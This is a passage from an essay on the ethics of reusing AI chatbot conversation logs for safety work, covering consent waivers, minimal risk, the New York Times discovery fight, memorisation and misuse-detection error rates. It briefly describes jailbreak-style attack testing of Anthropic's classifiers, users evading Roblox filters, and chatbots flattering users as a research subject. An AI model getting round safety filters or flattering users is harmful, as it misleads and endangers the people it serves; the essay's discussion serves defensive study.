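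The team relied on Facebook's Data Use Policy, which users agree to when they open an account, as "constituting informed consent for this research". Cornell's review board decided that the university's programme for protecting research subjects did not cover the project, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Only Kramer ran the experiment and analysed the data, but the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, so Cornell's researchers helped plan the experiment.

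After a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not prevent the researchers from using the data. He was still concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been "fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and letting people opt out. The rule did not cover the experiment because Facebook ran and paid for it, but a federally funded university doing the same thing would have needed consent or a waiver.

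James Grimmelmann, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, thought the experiment might also be illegal. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* describes his argument that a Maryland law extends the Common Rule to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it. He and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry complained to the state's attorney general about Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, which had also run experiments. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*. If Grimmelmann is right, an AI company that funds its own research would still have to follow the rule when it studies people in Maryland.

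The bioethicist Michelle Meyer gave the best-known defence of such experiments in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). She argues that it is a mistake to be more suspicious of a company that tests two versions of a product than of one that imposes either version on everybody. She calls this reaction the "A/B illusion". Companies constantly change their products without testing the effects, and few people object, but when a company gives each version to half its users and compares the results, people see those users as guinea pigs. In her view, responsible companies should test their practices continually, and are sometimes morally obliged to.

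Meyer's argument works well for evaluating classifiers. A company that releases a new safety classifier without checking it on real conversations may lock out thousands of novelists and never find out. It would be perverse to criticise another company more harshly for running the check. But her argument assumes that the company was entitled to impose either version, and comparing the two doesn't help if users have a legitimate complaint about both.

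The argument also has little bearing on privacy. The A/B illusion concerns whether assigning people to different conditions is worse than treating them all alike. Most safety work with chat logs doesn't assign people to conditions, and the novelist objects to the company's reuse of what she wrote. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, argues that scientific experiments on users raise serious concerns when companies run them without consent or institutional oversight. Someone could accept Meyer's point about product tests and still agree with Grimmelmann about oversight.

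Facebook took most of the criticism for a study it had published, and other companies could have concluded that it was safer not to publish. That possibility should worry both sides, because if outsiders ask about consent only when a paper appears, companies can avoid the question by not writing papers. When Facebook announced new research practices later that year, Meyer (2014) said she was delighted that it would keep publishing at least some of its work in peer-reviewed journals.

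### OpenAI's two studies of emotional use

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of how people use ChatGPT emotionally. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people, asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and assigned them to different topics and to text or one of two voice styles. The 981 people who finished received $100 each. Participants who spent longer with the chatbot each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, though this doesn't show that the extra time was the cause.

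For their trial, OpenAI and MIT obtained approval from an institutional review board and explicit informed consent from participants to collect their conversations and analyse data about them as individuals. OpenAI's researchers removed any stray personal details from the data before passing it to MIT. OpenAI is a private company, like Facebook, so the trial shows that a private company can follow the research rules for this kind of work when it chooses to.

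In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The classifiers looked for signs such as loneliness, low self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. Each day the researchers identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, and they kept following everyone they identified. Their main analysis covered about 6,000 of these heavy users, whose conversations were mostly in English, over three months.

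No person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the classifiers' labels for the study. But they stored those labels under OpenAI's internal user identifiers to see whether each person became more emotional with the chatbot over time. They also offered users a pop-up survey, which included the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend." They received 4,076 responses and matched some heavy users' answers to the labels.

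Phang and colleagues do not report that a review board approved the traffic study or that users consented to the analysis of their conversations. In their privacy appendix, they say they followed OpenAI's own user data policy. Facebook's team had said something similar eleven years earlier. MIT's researchers advised on the survey questions, while OpenAI's staff analysed the traffic.

OpenAI's team wrote that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, particularly one that looks for psychological harm. This is a sensible reason for treating the two studies differently, because the trial gave people a chatbot personality that might have made them lonelier, whereas the traffic study did not change anyone's experience. By this standard, Facebook should have asked its users first.

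The line doesn't fully explain the difference in consent, though. The trial's participants agreed to both the experiment and the analysis of their individual data. The traffic study also analysed heavy users' data individually, over a longer period and on equally intimate subjects. The analysis was less intrusive because no humans read the conversations, but OpenAI still produced a record of which accounts showed signs of loneliness.

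Under the Common Rule, the traffic study would almost certainly count as research, because the team wanted to learn how people in general become attached to chatbots. The team would have difficulty claiming the exemption for secondary research, because it surveyed some of the same people and kept the labels linked to user identifiers. A university team with a federal grant would therefore probably have needed consent from the people it tracked, or a review board's agreement that recording signs of their loneliness for three months posed no more than minimal risk and met the other four conditions for a waiver.

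## Minimal risk

A review board judges whether a study like OpenAI's poses no more than minimal risk by estimating the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort it might cause. Under the Common Rule, the board compares this estimate with the harm or discomfort people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests.

According to the University of Washington's *minimal risk*, the university's board considers psychological, social, economic and legal risks as well as physical ones. Diné College (2024), a tribal college in Arizona, tells its researchers to consider "informational harm", which includes the risk that the information they collect gets someone identified or arrested, or damages their job or relationships. Almost all the harm a stored chat could cause is of this kind.

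### Whose daily life sets the baseline

The general definition doesn't specify whose daily life the board should use as the baseline. The federal rule for research on prisoners, which CustomsMobile reproduces, specifies the daily lives of "healthy persons". Boards and scholars have disagreed about whether the baseline for other subjects should be a healthy person's life or the subject's own.

If the baseline for minimal risk is the participant's own life, a researcher could call an extra bone marrow biopsy minimal risk for a cancer patient who has them regularly, but not for a healthy volunteer. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* sets out the objection that people who already face greater risks need more protection, not less.

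In 2008 SACHRP recommended that boards estimate the harm to the people actually in a study, but compare it with a fixed baseline, the familiar background risks in the life of "the average person". One of its example cases, in HHS's *Understanding Minimal Risk*, is an hour-long interview about end-of-life decisions with people recruited at a cancer treatment centre. Under SACHRP's approach, the board would estimate how much the interview might distress these patients, then compare that with the distress an average person ordinarily experiences.

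The University of Washington and Diné College also use a fixed baseline. The National Academies' *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014) reports some scholarly consensus on defining minimal risk, but says that eliminating all differences in interpretation is probably impossible and perhaps unwise. Another board could still use the subject's own life as the baseline.

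The choice of baseline matters for chat logs. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every night how to leave a violent husband. She already faces a serious risk that he will find out, so if her own life sets the baseline, a small chance of a leak looks ordinary. With a fixed baseline, the board compares how badly a leak could hurt her with the risks an average person runs. The fixed baseline is better here, because under the other one the danger she is in would make it easier to justify using her chats.

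### The argument that users already run these risks

A company could argue that chatting itself is now an ordinary risk:

1. Research poses minimal risk if its risks are no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life.
2. Chatting with an AI system is now part of ordinary daily life.
3. Everyone who chats already runs the risk that someone will read, leak or disclose the stored conversation.
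4. Reusing the conversation for safety work adds no risk greater than that.
5. So safety work with stored conversations poses minimal risk.

The second premise is hard to deny. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that over a billion people use its models each week.

In court, OpenAI has gone further than the third premise. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), it argued that a user could not sue because she had consented to terms warning that it might disclose her prompts to third parties. The argument about minimal risk doesn't depend on her consent, since people ordinarily encounter many risks they never agreed to.

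The main objection is that the company created the baseline risk that research is compared with. A stored chat can leak only because the company stores it. If a company kept every conversation forever and let all its staff read them, the ordinary risk of chatting would rise, and new research uses would more easily count as minimal risk.

SACHRP's fixed baseline doesn't fully solve this problem. Once a billion people use chatbots, the companies' storage practices affect the average person's life too. A board would have to leave the risks the company itself imposes out of the baseline, and compare the research's risks with those of something like keeping email or having a medical record.

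The company can fairly reply that many users want their old chats and benefit from being able to return to them, so it would be odd to treat all of the risk from storage as an imposition. But this defends only the storage users want. A mistaken flag lets Anthropic keep the novelist's deleted poisoning scene for up to two years instead of 30 days, and the extra exposure comes entirely from the safety work. The fourth premise is therefore false for flagged conversations, and a board would have to examine the specific ways a stored chat can cause harm.

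### What the logs contain

The harm from any disclosure depends on what people have typed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories of 300 paid volunteers in the United States and four European countries, which contain about 825,000 exchanges up to January 2026. GPT-4o, the language model used to label the data, found personal data in 35% of all conversations, 51% of those about health and more than half of those about mental health. Health information appeared in 11.7% of all exchanges.

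These percentages don't describe all users. The volunteers each had at least 100 conversations, and people with the most to hide may have declined to take part.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from donated chat histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. For 1,057 users, they then removed the messages in which people described themselves and asked a language model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

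The model also mistook half the women for men. Someone who reads a stripped log can therefore learn things the user never stated and also form false beliefs about her.

People may be more candid with a chatbot than with anyone they know. One student interviewed for *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had told ChatGPT about fears that would be hard "to even share with a close friend". OpenAI has warned that its chat logs often run to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

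### Staff, contractors and breaches

Project Lily established that outside contractors read ordinary users' chats. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

If a contractor reads a chat, the likely harm for most users is embarrassment, and they may never learn that anyone read it. Serious harm would usually require a reader who recognised the user or misused what she wrote, which is less likely if few people have access. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a future system in which software would detect safety problems and only serious cases might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". A board would have to assess the readers who have access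 now.

A breach could expose many more people at once. OpenAI calls itself "one of the most targeted organizations in the world" and names organised criminals and state intelligence services among its adversaries. This is evidence that attackers want the data, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

Chats have also become public without anyone hacking into them. Field (2025) reported in July that anyone who knew where to look could find ChatGPT conversations in which people seemed to confess to crimes or share trade secrets. These users had created public links and ticked a box that made the chats searchable, though some had probably misunderstood what they were agreeing to. OpenAI soon removed the option.

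Users can still be identified from their logs after their names are removed. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them. OpenAI (2025) recounted this episode in a court filing while trying to keep its users' chats from the same newspaper.

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT without permission. Other newspapers and a group of authors have brought related claims. In May 2024 the newspapers asked for chat logs related to their content, which could show whether ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI said it stored old conversations in compressed form and couldn't search them without decompressing them, so the two sides eventually agreed to use a sample.

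OpenAI and the newspapers spent much of 2025 arguing about the size of the sample. The newspapers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May and later asked the court for 120 million, before accepting OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI says the sample was random and covered consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and education customers and developers who build on OpenAI's models.

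In October 2025 the newspapers asked for all 20 million conversations in the sample. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' works. The newspapers estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI offered classifier labels describing how people used ChatGPT.

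On November 7, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample with identifying details removed. She reasoned that even unrelated chats could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. She also cited a music publishers' lawsuit in which Anthropic had to produce five million records, though OpenAI said Anthropic had volunteered them. On December 3, Wang refused to reconsider, and a day later she extended the order to the authors.

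OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that its software removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers but was not designed to remove private facts such as medical details or personal finances. The users had no part in the case and no opportunity to object. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had let the Times withhold its own logs of using OpenAI's models.

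Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data protected users well enough (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). He also held that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein thought users had a weaker privacy interest in conversations they had "voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI" (quoted in Pearl Cohen, *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*).

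OpenAI complied, with access controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Accused of Lying to Court in Newspaper Lawsuit* (2026), their lead lawyer accuses the company of claiming that searching its logs was infeasible and invasive while hiding that it had already run such searches. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI had assembled about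 78 million de-identified chats for internal use before the Times sued. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had still not decided the central copyright questions at the start of November 2026.

OpenAI held tens of billions of logs. If the archive contained 20 billion conversations, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection for the original sample. A user with 461 conversations in the archive, the average among volunteers in the study by Karnam and colleagues, would have had roughly a 37% chance that at least one went to the plaintiffs.

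Few people ordinarily face a one in three chance that strangers' lawyers will obtain some of their private writing. But the probable harm to most users is small, because only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and consultants could see the chats, and they were not allowed to publish them.

Stein's ruling doesn't settle whether the risk was minimal by a review board's standard. He had to balance users' privacy against the plaintiffs' need for evidence, but a board deciding whether a risk is minimal can't excuse a larger one because the results would be useful. The case does show that a company can't promise its users that chats kept for safety work will be used only for that purpose. Building a research collection also creates records that future litigants could request.

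### Models that repeat their training data

A model trained on a conversation might later reproduce part of it for a stranger, which researchers call memorisation. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), some leading commercial models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text. Chatbots usually don't reveal this text under standard extraction methods, but further training on new data can make them reproduce it. Researchers got pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT this way.

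Unlike private chats, newspaper articles may appear on many websites and therefore many times in the training data. Repetition is one factor researchers vary when they test for leaks. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes training two small models on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, with some emails repeated more often than others. The researchers then gave each model the words before a phone number and checked whether it completed the number exactly. To try this on the novelist, an attacker would need to know or guess some of what she wrote.

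*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models trained on dialogue. Researchers attacked bots that perform tasks for users and tried to recover details from the conversations used to train them. Without any prior information about a conversation, up to 67% of the single details they extracted, such as phone numbers, were genuine. When they supplied part of a record, this rose to 100% in the best case. These percentages measure how many of the extracted details were genuine, not how much of the training data was recovered.

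We can't tell from the newspaper extracts or the task bots how often Claude or ChatGPT would repeat a private chat. The chance that a model repeats any one conversation is probably very low, especially if it appears only once in the training data. The risk also depends on the type of model the company trains. A safety classifier that returns only a score can't reproduce the novelist's chapter for another user, but a model that writes text might. Anthropic's terms allow it to train both types on flagged chats.

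### People who never used the chatbot

Users also write about other people. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8% of exchanges, slightly more than the share that contained health information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) also describes users who disclosed details about friends and relatives without those people's knowledge or consent.

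A board that considered only account holders would miss some of the people at risk. If the novelist mentions that her brother is in treatment for addiction, he has as much to lose from a leak as she does. He accepted no terms, has no account to delete and may never have used a chatbot, so the argument that users already run these risks doesn't apply to him. He could also be a human subject if a researcher can readily identify him from the chat.

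### False flags

Misuse detection can harm people even if no chat leaks. The following example is illustrative, and its error rates don't come from any company.

Suppose a classifier scans 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. Its recall is 90%, so it flags 900 of the harmful conversations and misses 100. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 100,000 of the 99,999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the roughly 100,900 flags, or 0.9%, are correct.

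Harmful conversations are so rare that a classifier that clears 99.9% of innocent conversations still flags far more innocent conversations than harmful ones. A user with 461 innocent conversations would have about a 37% chance of at least one false flag if each conversation carried the same independent 0.1% risk. The chance would be higher for a crime writer, whose innocent conversations can resemble harmful ones.

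The company could run a second automated check on everything the first one flagged. Suppose the second check has the same recall and false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first's, so it is no more likely than usual to flag an innocent chat that the first check wrongly flagged. The second check would then flag 810 of the 900 harmful conversations and only about 100 of the innocent ones.

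Treating the two checks' errors as independent is a strong assumption. The first classifier wrongly flagged the poisoning scene because it reads like a plan, and another classifier could easily do the same. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false flags, about 50,000 innocent conversations remain flagged.

| | Harmful chats flagged | Innocent chats flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
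|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Two checks, independent errors | 810 | About 100 | 89% |
| Two checks, half of false flags repeated | 810 | About 50,000 | 1.6% |

Even with a successful second check, the company misses 190 harmful conversations instead of 100. If people instead read every chat flagged by the first check, they would read about 100,000 innocent conversations. If 35% of these contained personal data, as in the sample studied by Karnam and colleagues, the reviewers would see personal details in about 35,000 of them. To show that its detection is low risk, a company would have to measure how often its checks make the same mistakes, particularly on fiction.

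### Risk to each person and total harm

Suppose a safety programme gives each user a 1 in 10 million chance of serious harm, such as losing a job after a leak. That risk is tiny for any one user, but across 1.2 billion users the expected number of people harmed is 120.

A review board deciding whether the risk is minimal would look at each person's chance of harm. Under guidance from the US National Science Foundation, the board multiplies the likelihood that subjects will experience harm by its severity, then compares the result with the risks of daily life. That comparison makes sense only for an individual, because a total such as 120 job losses is not part of anyone's daily life. The definition of minimal risk does not include the number of people in the study. If boards used the total, they would have to refuse a very large study that exposed each person to less danger than a small one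 they had approved.

Yet the company makes one decision for all 1.2 billion people. Even if each user can reasonably ignore the risk, it can be almost certain that somebody will be harmed. The total risk across users should affect how much the company spends on safeguards and whether a regulator takes an interest, even if it doesn't change the board's finding.

Some users may also face a much higher risk than the average. If all 120 came from a group of 1.2 million users who discuss violence at home, each person in that group would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. Under SACHRP's advice to consider how vulnerable the actual subjects are, the board would have to take this higher risk into account. It could approve the work for most users but require the company to exclude that group's conversations.

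### Findings for the three uses

Alignment research can meet the standard of minimal risk. Using software to count flattering replies in old chats adds very little to anyone's risk if nobody reads the text and the researchers keep only totals and don't prolong storage. OpenAI's traffic study is a harder case, because a leak of its account-linked labels could have exposed a list of vulnerable users. A careful board would probably have required strict limits on access and a date for deleting the links between labels and accounts before it agreed that the risk was minimal.

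Classifier training can meet the minimal-risk standard only if the company limits who labels the chats, deletes its training copies promptly, and keeps the chats out of the training data for models that generate text. Anthropic's terms for flagged chats don't guarantee the last two. The company's practice may be more careful than its terms, but a board shouldn't find minimal risk based on the terms alone.

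Misuse detection as a whole does not meet the minimal-risk standard. Scanning does little harm to the great majority of users, whose chats are never flagged, and people already encounter spam filters and fraud checks in daily life. But a flag can lead to a ban or a police report, and the vast majority of people flagged may be innocent unless later checks catch the mistakes. A company may have good reason to look for poisoners, but it can't rely on a consent waiver meant for research that puts nobody at more than minimal risk.

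## Whether users could practicably be asked

To waive consent, a review board must also find that the researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver. In the hospital example, the board could accept this for 40,000 former patients but not for sixty current ones. Most chatbot users are like the current patients because they keep coming back, and the company can show them a consent request when they do.

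### How SACHRP reads "practicably"

In 2008 SACHRP gave "practicable" its ordinary meaning, something people can do with the means and resources available. It advised boards to consider whether researchers could still carry out the study if they had to get consent. It said that it isn't enough that getting consent would be difficult, and that boards should not decide the matter solely on convenience, cost or speed.

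A board can find it impracticable to ask for consent if asking would damage a study's scientific validity. The people who agree may be so unlike the rest that they skew the results, or so many may have died or moved that too few remain for the study to show anything. Telling people the purpose of a study can also change how they behave. SACHRP accepts some ethical reasons too, such as when researchers would have to reattach names to anonymous records to contact people, or when a letter might distress a family. It also suggests that boards consider whether the researchers have a sound reason for not studying people who can give consent, and an AI company will often find it hard to give one.

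Some ethicists think that bias doesn't make asking for consent impractical. Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022), in *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, reviewed 42 articles and found four meanings of "impractical". Asking may be too demanding for the researchers, make the results invalid, harm the participants, or be meaningless to them. The reviewers accept that researchers can't ask people who have died or can't be traced. But if bias is the only problem, they argue, researchers can still ask everybody, and the bias matters because it reduces the study's social value.

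*Impracticable to seek consent*, a page from the Australian Law Reform Commission, reports a similar doubt from the country's National Health and Medical Research Council. The council says it is unclear whether "impracticable" covers cases where researchers can contact people but asking for their consent would damage the science.

SACHRP's reading fits the American regulation better, because the regulation is about whether the research is practicable and social value isn't among the five findings. If American boards followed Laurijssen and colleagues, they couldn't consider bias under any of those findings. A company that can show every user a prompt could then rarely claim that asking was impractical, and would have to argue from the benefit to the public instead.

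Laurijssen and colleagues also warn that if committees accept this excuse too easily, researchers may design studies in ways that make consent infeasible, for instance by cutting back on logistics. The warning applies to AI companies because they design their own products, so if Anthropic has no way to ask the novelist about her flagged chat, it is because the company hasn't built one.

### Three different obstacles

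A company that says it can't ask its users could mean that it can't reach them, that too few of them would agree, or that those who agreed would be unrepresentative. People often treat these as a single claim, but a company could be right about one and wrong about another.

The claim that users are hard to reach is weak. Anthropic showed existing users its new training setting in 2025, and OpenAI's researchers showed a pop-up survey to people who were using ChatGPT. The number of users doesn't support the claim either. Many of the articles that Laurijssen and colleagues reviewed describe consent as impractical because a study has so many participants, but none of them defines how many is too many. Numbers matter when a nurse has to visit each patient, but software can show a question to a billion people almost as easily as to a thousand.

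Some people can't practicably be asked. Former users may have closed their accounts or died. The novelist's brother, whose addiction treatment she mentioned in a chat, has no account, and the company couldn't ask for his consent without contacting him about something his sister had said in private. SACHRP's concern about the harm of asking is serious in his case.

Whether enough users would agree depends on what the company wants to study. If only 1% of 1.2 billion users agreed, the company would still have chats from 12 million people, far more than it needs to count flattering replies. But 12 million people might not be enough to study something very rare.

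Rates of agreement also vary widely with how people are asked. *The impact of requiring patient authorization* (1998) reports that 90.6% of 15,997 patients at an American practice let researchers use their medical records. *REPRESENT*, a study of more than 40,000 people admitted to a Swiss hospital in one year, found that 64% had not given the hospital's general consent to research. It calls these patients a "silent" majority, which suggests that many of them never answered rather than refused. A chatbot company could avoid most non-responses by showing two equally prominent buttons and waiting for the user to press one.

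### Consent bias in medicine

The most serious of the three claims is that consenting users would be unrepresentative. Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades, and the best-known case is Canada's national stroke registry. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that the registry enrolled 39.3% of eligible patients in its first phase and 50.6% in its second. Among enrolled patients, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those not enrolled. A registry limited to consenting patients would therefore have understated the death rate by more than half.

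Seeking consent also used up a quarter of the budget, according to *Ethical issues in implementation research*. By SACHRP's standard, that expense alone wouldn't justify a waiver, but the missing deaths would, because a stroke registry with such an inaccurate death rate is of little use.

Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009) report in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* that the bias was serious enough for the investigators to stop their follow-up surveys and their work linking the registry to other records. They also note that staff could not approach every eligible patient, because some doctors did not give their approval and some patients were unavailable, as a patient who dies on the first night would be. Some of the bias therefore came from failing to ask people, and a chatbot company would have much less of this problem.

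Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that had asked patients for permission to use their records. Of 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% agreed, with rates in individual studies from 36.6% to 92.9%. All six studies that compared the health of participants and non-participants found differences, but in no consistent direction. In two studies the participants were sicker or more disabled, and in two others they were less disabled. A company therefore can't predict from these medical studies which way asking for consent would skew its own data.

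The size of the bias also varies. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, studied 2,202 men who had their first prostate biopsy at a veterans' hospital in North Carolina. A waiver let the researchers read every man's chart. They had also invited the men to join a separate study that required written consent, and 56% did. Biopsies found cancer in 58% of the men who signed and 69% of those who did not. If the researchers had used only the men who signed, they would have put the cancer rate at 58% instead of 63%. That error is worth correcting, but it is much smaller than the stroke registry's. The men were also deciding whether to give blood and fill in questionnaires, so some who declined might have been willing to share their charts.

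Requiring consent can remove an entire group from the data. Macleod and Watt (2008), in *The impact of consent on observational research*, revisited a study of women with breast cancer whose records they had read without asking for consent. When they kept only the women who later consented, the data no longer included anyone whose cancer was locally advanced or had spread by the time she sought care. The smaller dataset alone would not have revealed that these women were missing.

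At the American practice where almost everybody agreed, refusal rates were highest among patients who had come about their mental health, an injury or their eyes, and among women aged 39 or older. This may be the most relevant detail for chatbots, because if chatbot users behave similarly, a company that asked for consent would lose a larger share of chats about depression than of chats about recipes or spreadsheets.

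### Finding people who don't want to be found

The argument that consent couldn't work is strongest for misuse detection. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 1.2 million users and 120 of them, or 1 in 10,000, are planning to harm someone. The company asks everyone for permission to search their chats, and 60% of the ordinary users agree, but only 5% of the abusers do, which is 6 people.

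| Whose chats the company can search | Ordinary users | Abusers | Apparent rate of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 1,199,880 | 120 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Those of users who agree, if 60% of both groups do | 719,928 | 72 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Those of users who agree, if only 5% of abusers do | 719,928 | 6 | About 1 in 120,000 |

The company finds at most 6 of the 120 abusers and misses at least 95% of them. It also underestimates how common abuse is. The apparent rate is roughly one-twelfth of the true rate, because only 5% of abusers agree to have their chats searched, compared with 60% of everyone else. A company that knew both percentages could correct its estimate, but it can't learn how often abusers agree without searching the chats of users who refused.

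Even if abusers agreed as often as everyone else, the company would estimate the rate of abuse correctly but still miss 48 of the 120. A representative sample is enough for a researcher measuring how common something is, but a company trying to prevent a poisoning has to find the person planning it.

Nobody knows how many abusers would agree to have their conversations used. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free use of OpenAI's models in return for agreeing to let researchers collect and publish their chats. It contains a good deal of toxic material, so some people misbehave even after agreeing to share what they type. But they used the service anonymously, and someone planning a real crime would have much more to lose.

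There is better evidence that determined abusers try to avoid detection. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) examines messages on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. When the platform's filter caught users, they misspelled words, used code or split a message over several lines until it got through. Refusing consent would be an even easier way for them to avoid detection. A small number of users sent most of the harmful messages, so a company could lose most of the evidence if only a handful of people refused.

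The company could instead require users to let it search their conversations as a condition of having an account. That would prevent abusers from opting out, but it would be much the same as the current arrangement, and users would not be choosing freely.

A board could therefore readily find that misuse detection isn't practicable if users must consent. It still couldn't waive the consent requirement, because the work poses more than minimal risk.

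### Training classifiers on other data

Classifier developers need examples of harmful and harmless conversations that resemble what people will type. These examples don't have to include any particular user's chats, and a language model can write many of them.

Anthropic trained its constitutional classifiers, which it described in early 2025, on text written by a language model. Developers first wrote a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow or block. For example, the classifiers should allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas. The model then used the list to write many requests and replies of both kinds, translate them into other languages, and rewrite them in the styles people use to get around safeguards. The developers trained one classifier on this text to check what users send and another to check what the chatbot answers.

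In an automated test, 86% of 10,000 attack prompts succeeded against the unprotected model, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place. A company would therefore struggle to persuade a board that it needs its users' flagged chats to build a useful classifier.

Developers can't use examples made up by a model to find out whether the classifiers would block too many innocent requests, because that depends on what people really ask. Anthropic tested this on real Claude traffic, where refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. But developers could use volunteers' chats instead, since almost any large group of ordinary users will send mostly innocent requests.

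Simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that affect training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots with simulated users, then compared them in a study with 283 people. When the simulated user was a language model told to play a person, participants preferred the trained chatbot to the original 51% of the time, barely above chance. When the researchers built the simulator from real conversations in WildChat, the figure rose to 58%.

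Role-played users tend to be too cooperative and to write too neatly. On a separate benchmark, the WildChat simulator had its largest advantage in creative writing, where a safety classifier is also likely to mistake a novelist for someone planning a poisoning. Suh and colleagues studied chatbots, not classifiers, so this is only indirect evidence that classifiers need real chats. It also doesn't support using chats without consent, because the people who contributed to WildChat had agreed.

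A company that wants the novelist's chapter could ask her for it. A chat like hers becomes valuable as training data once a reviewer has read it and found it harmless. The company could then tell her that its software flagged the chat by mistake and ask to use the text to avoid similar mistakes. She has good reason to agree, since she would like such mistakes to stop. Anthropic removes the user's ID from flagged chats before training on them, so it might object that asking her would require reconnecting the chat to her account. It could avoid this by asking before it removes the ID.

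Asking wouldn't work for chats that the reviewer thinks are really dangerous, because it would tell the user that the company had noticed, and the Roblox users show how quickly some people adapt when a filter catches them. Anthropic's terms don't distinguish these chats from ones that a reviewer has cleared, but a board reasonably could. It could accept that consent is impracticable for confirmed abuse, provided invented examples had proved inadequate, and refuse to accept it for cleared chats.

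### Studying chatbots with volunteers' conversations

Alignment researchers have even more alternatives, because much of what they study is common. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used chat histories from 2,626 Americans who chose to share them and were paid. The histories contained more than 1.1 million messages to ChatGPT and Gemini from July to October 2025, divided into about 395,000 conversations. If a chatbot flattered the user in 2% of those conversations, a researcher would have about 7,900 examples. The same collection would be useless for studying poisoners. If 1 in 10,000 users were poisoners, the expected number among 2,626 people would be about 0.26, even if poisoners were as willing as everyone else to share their histories.

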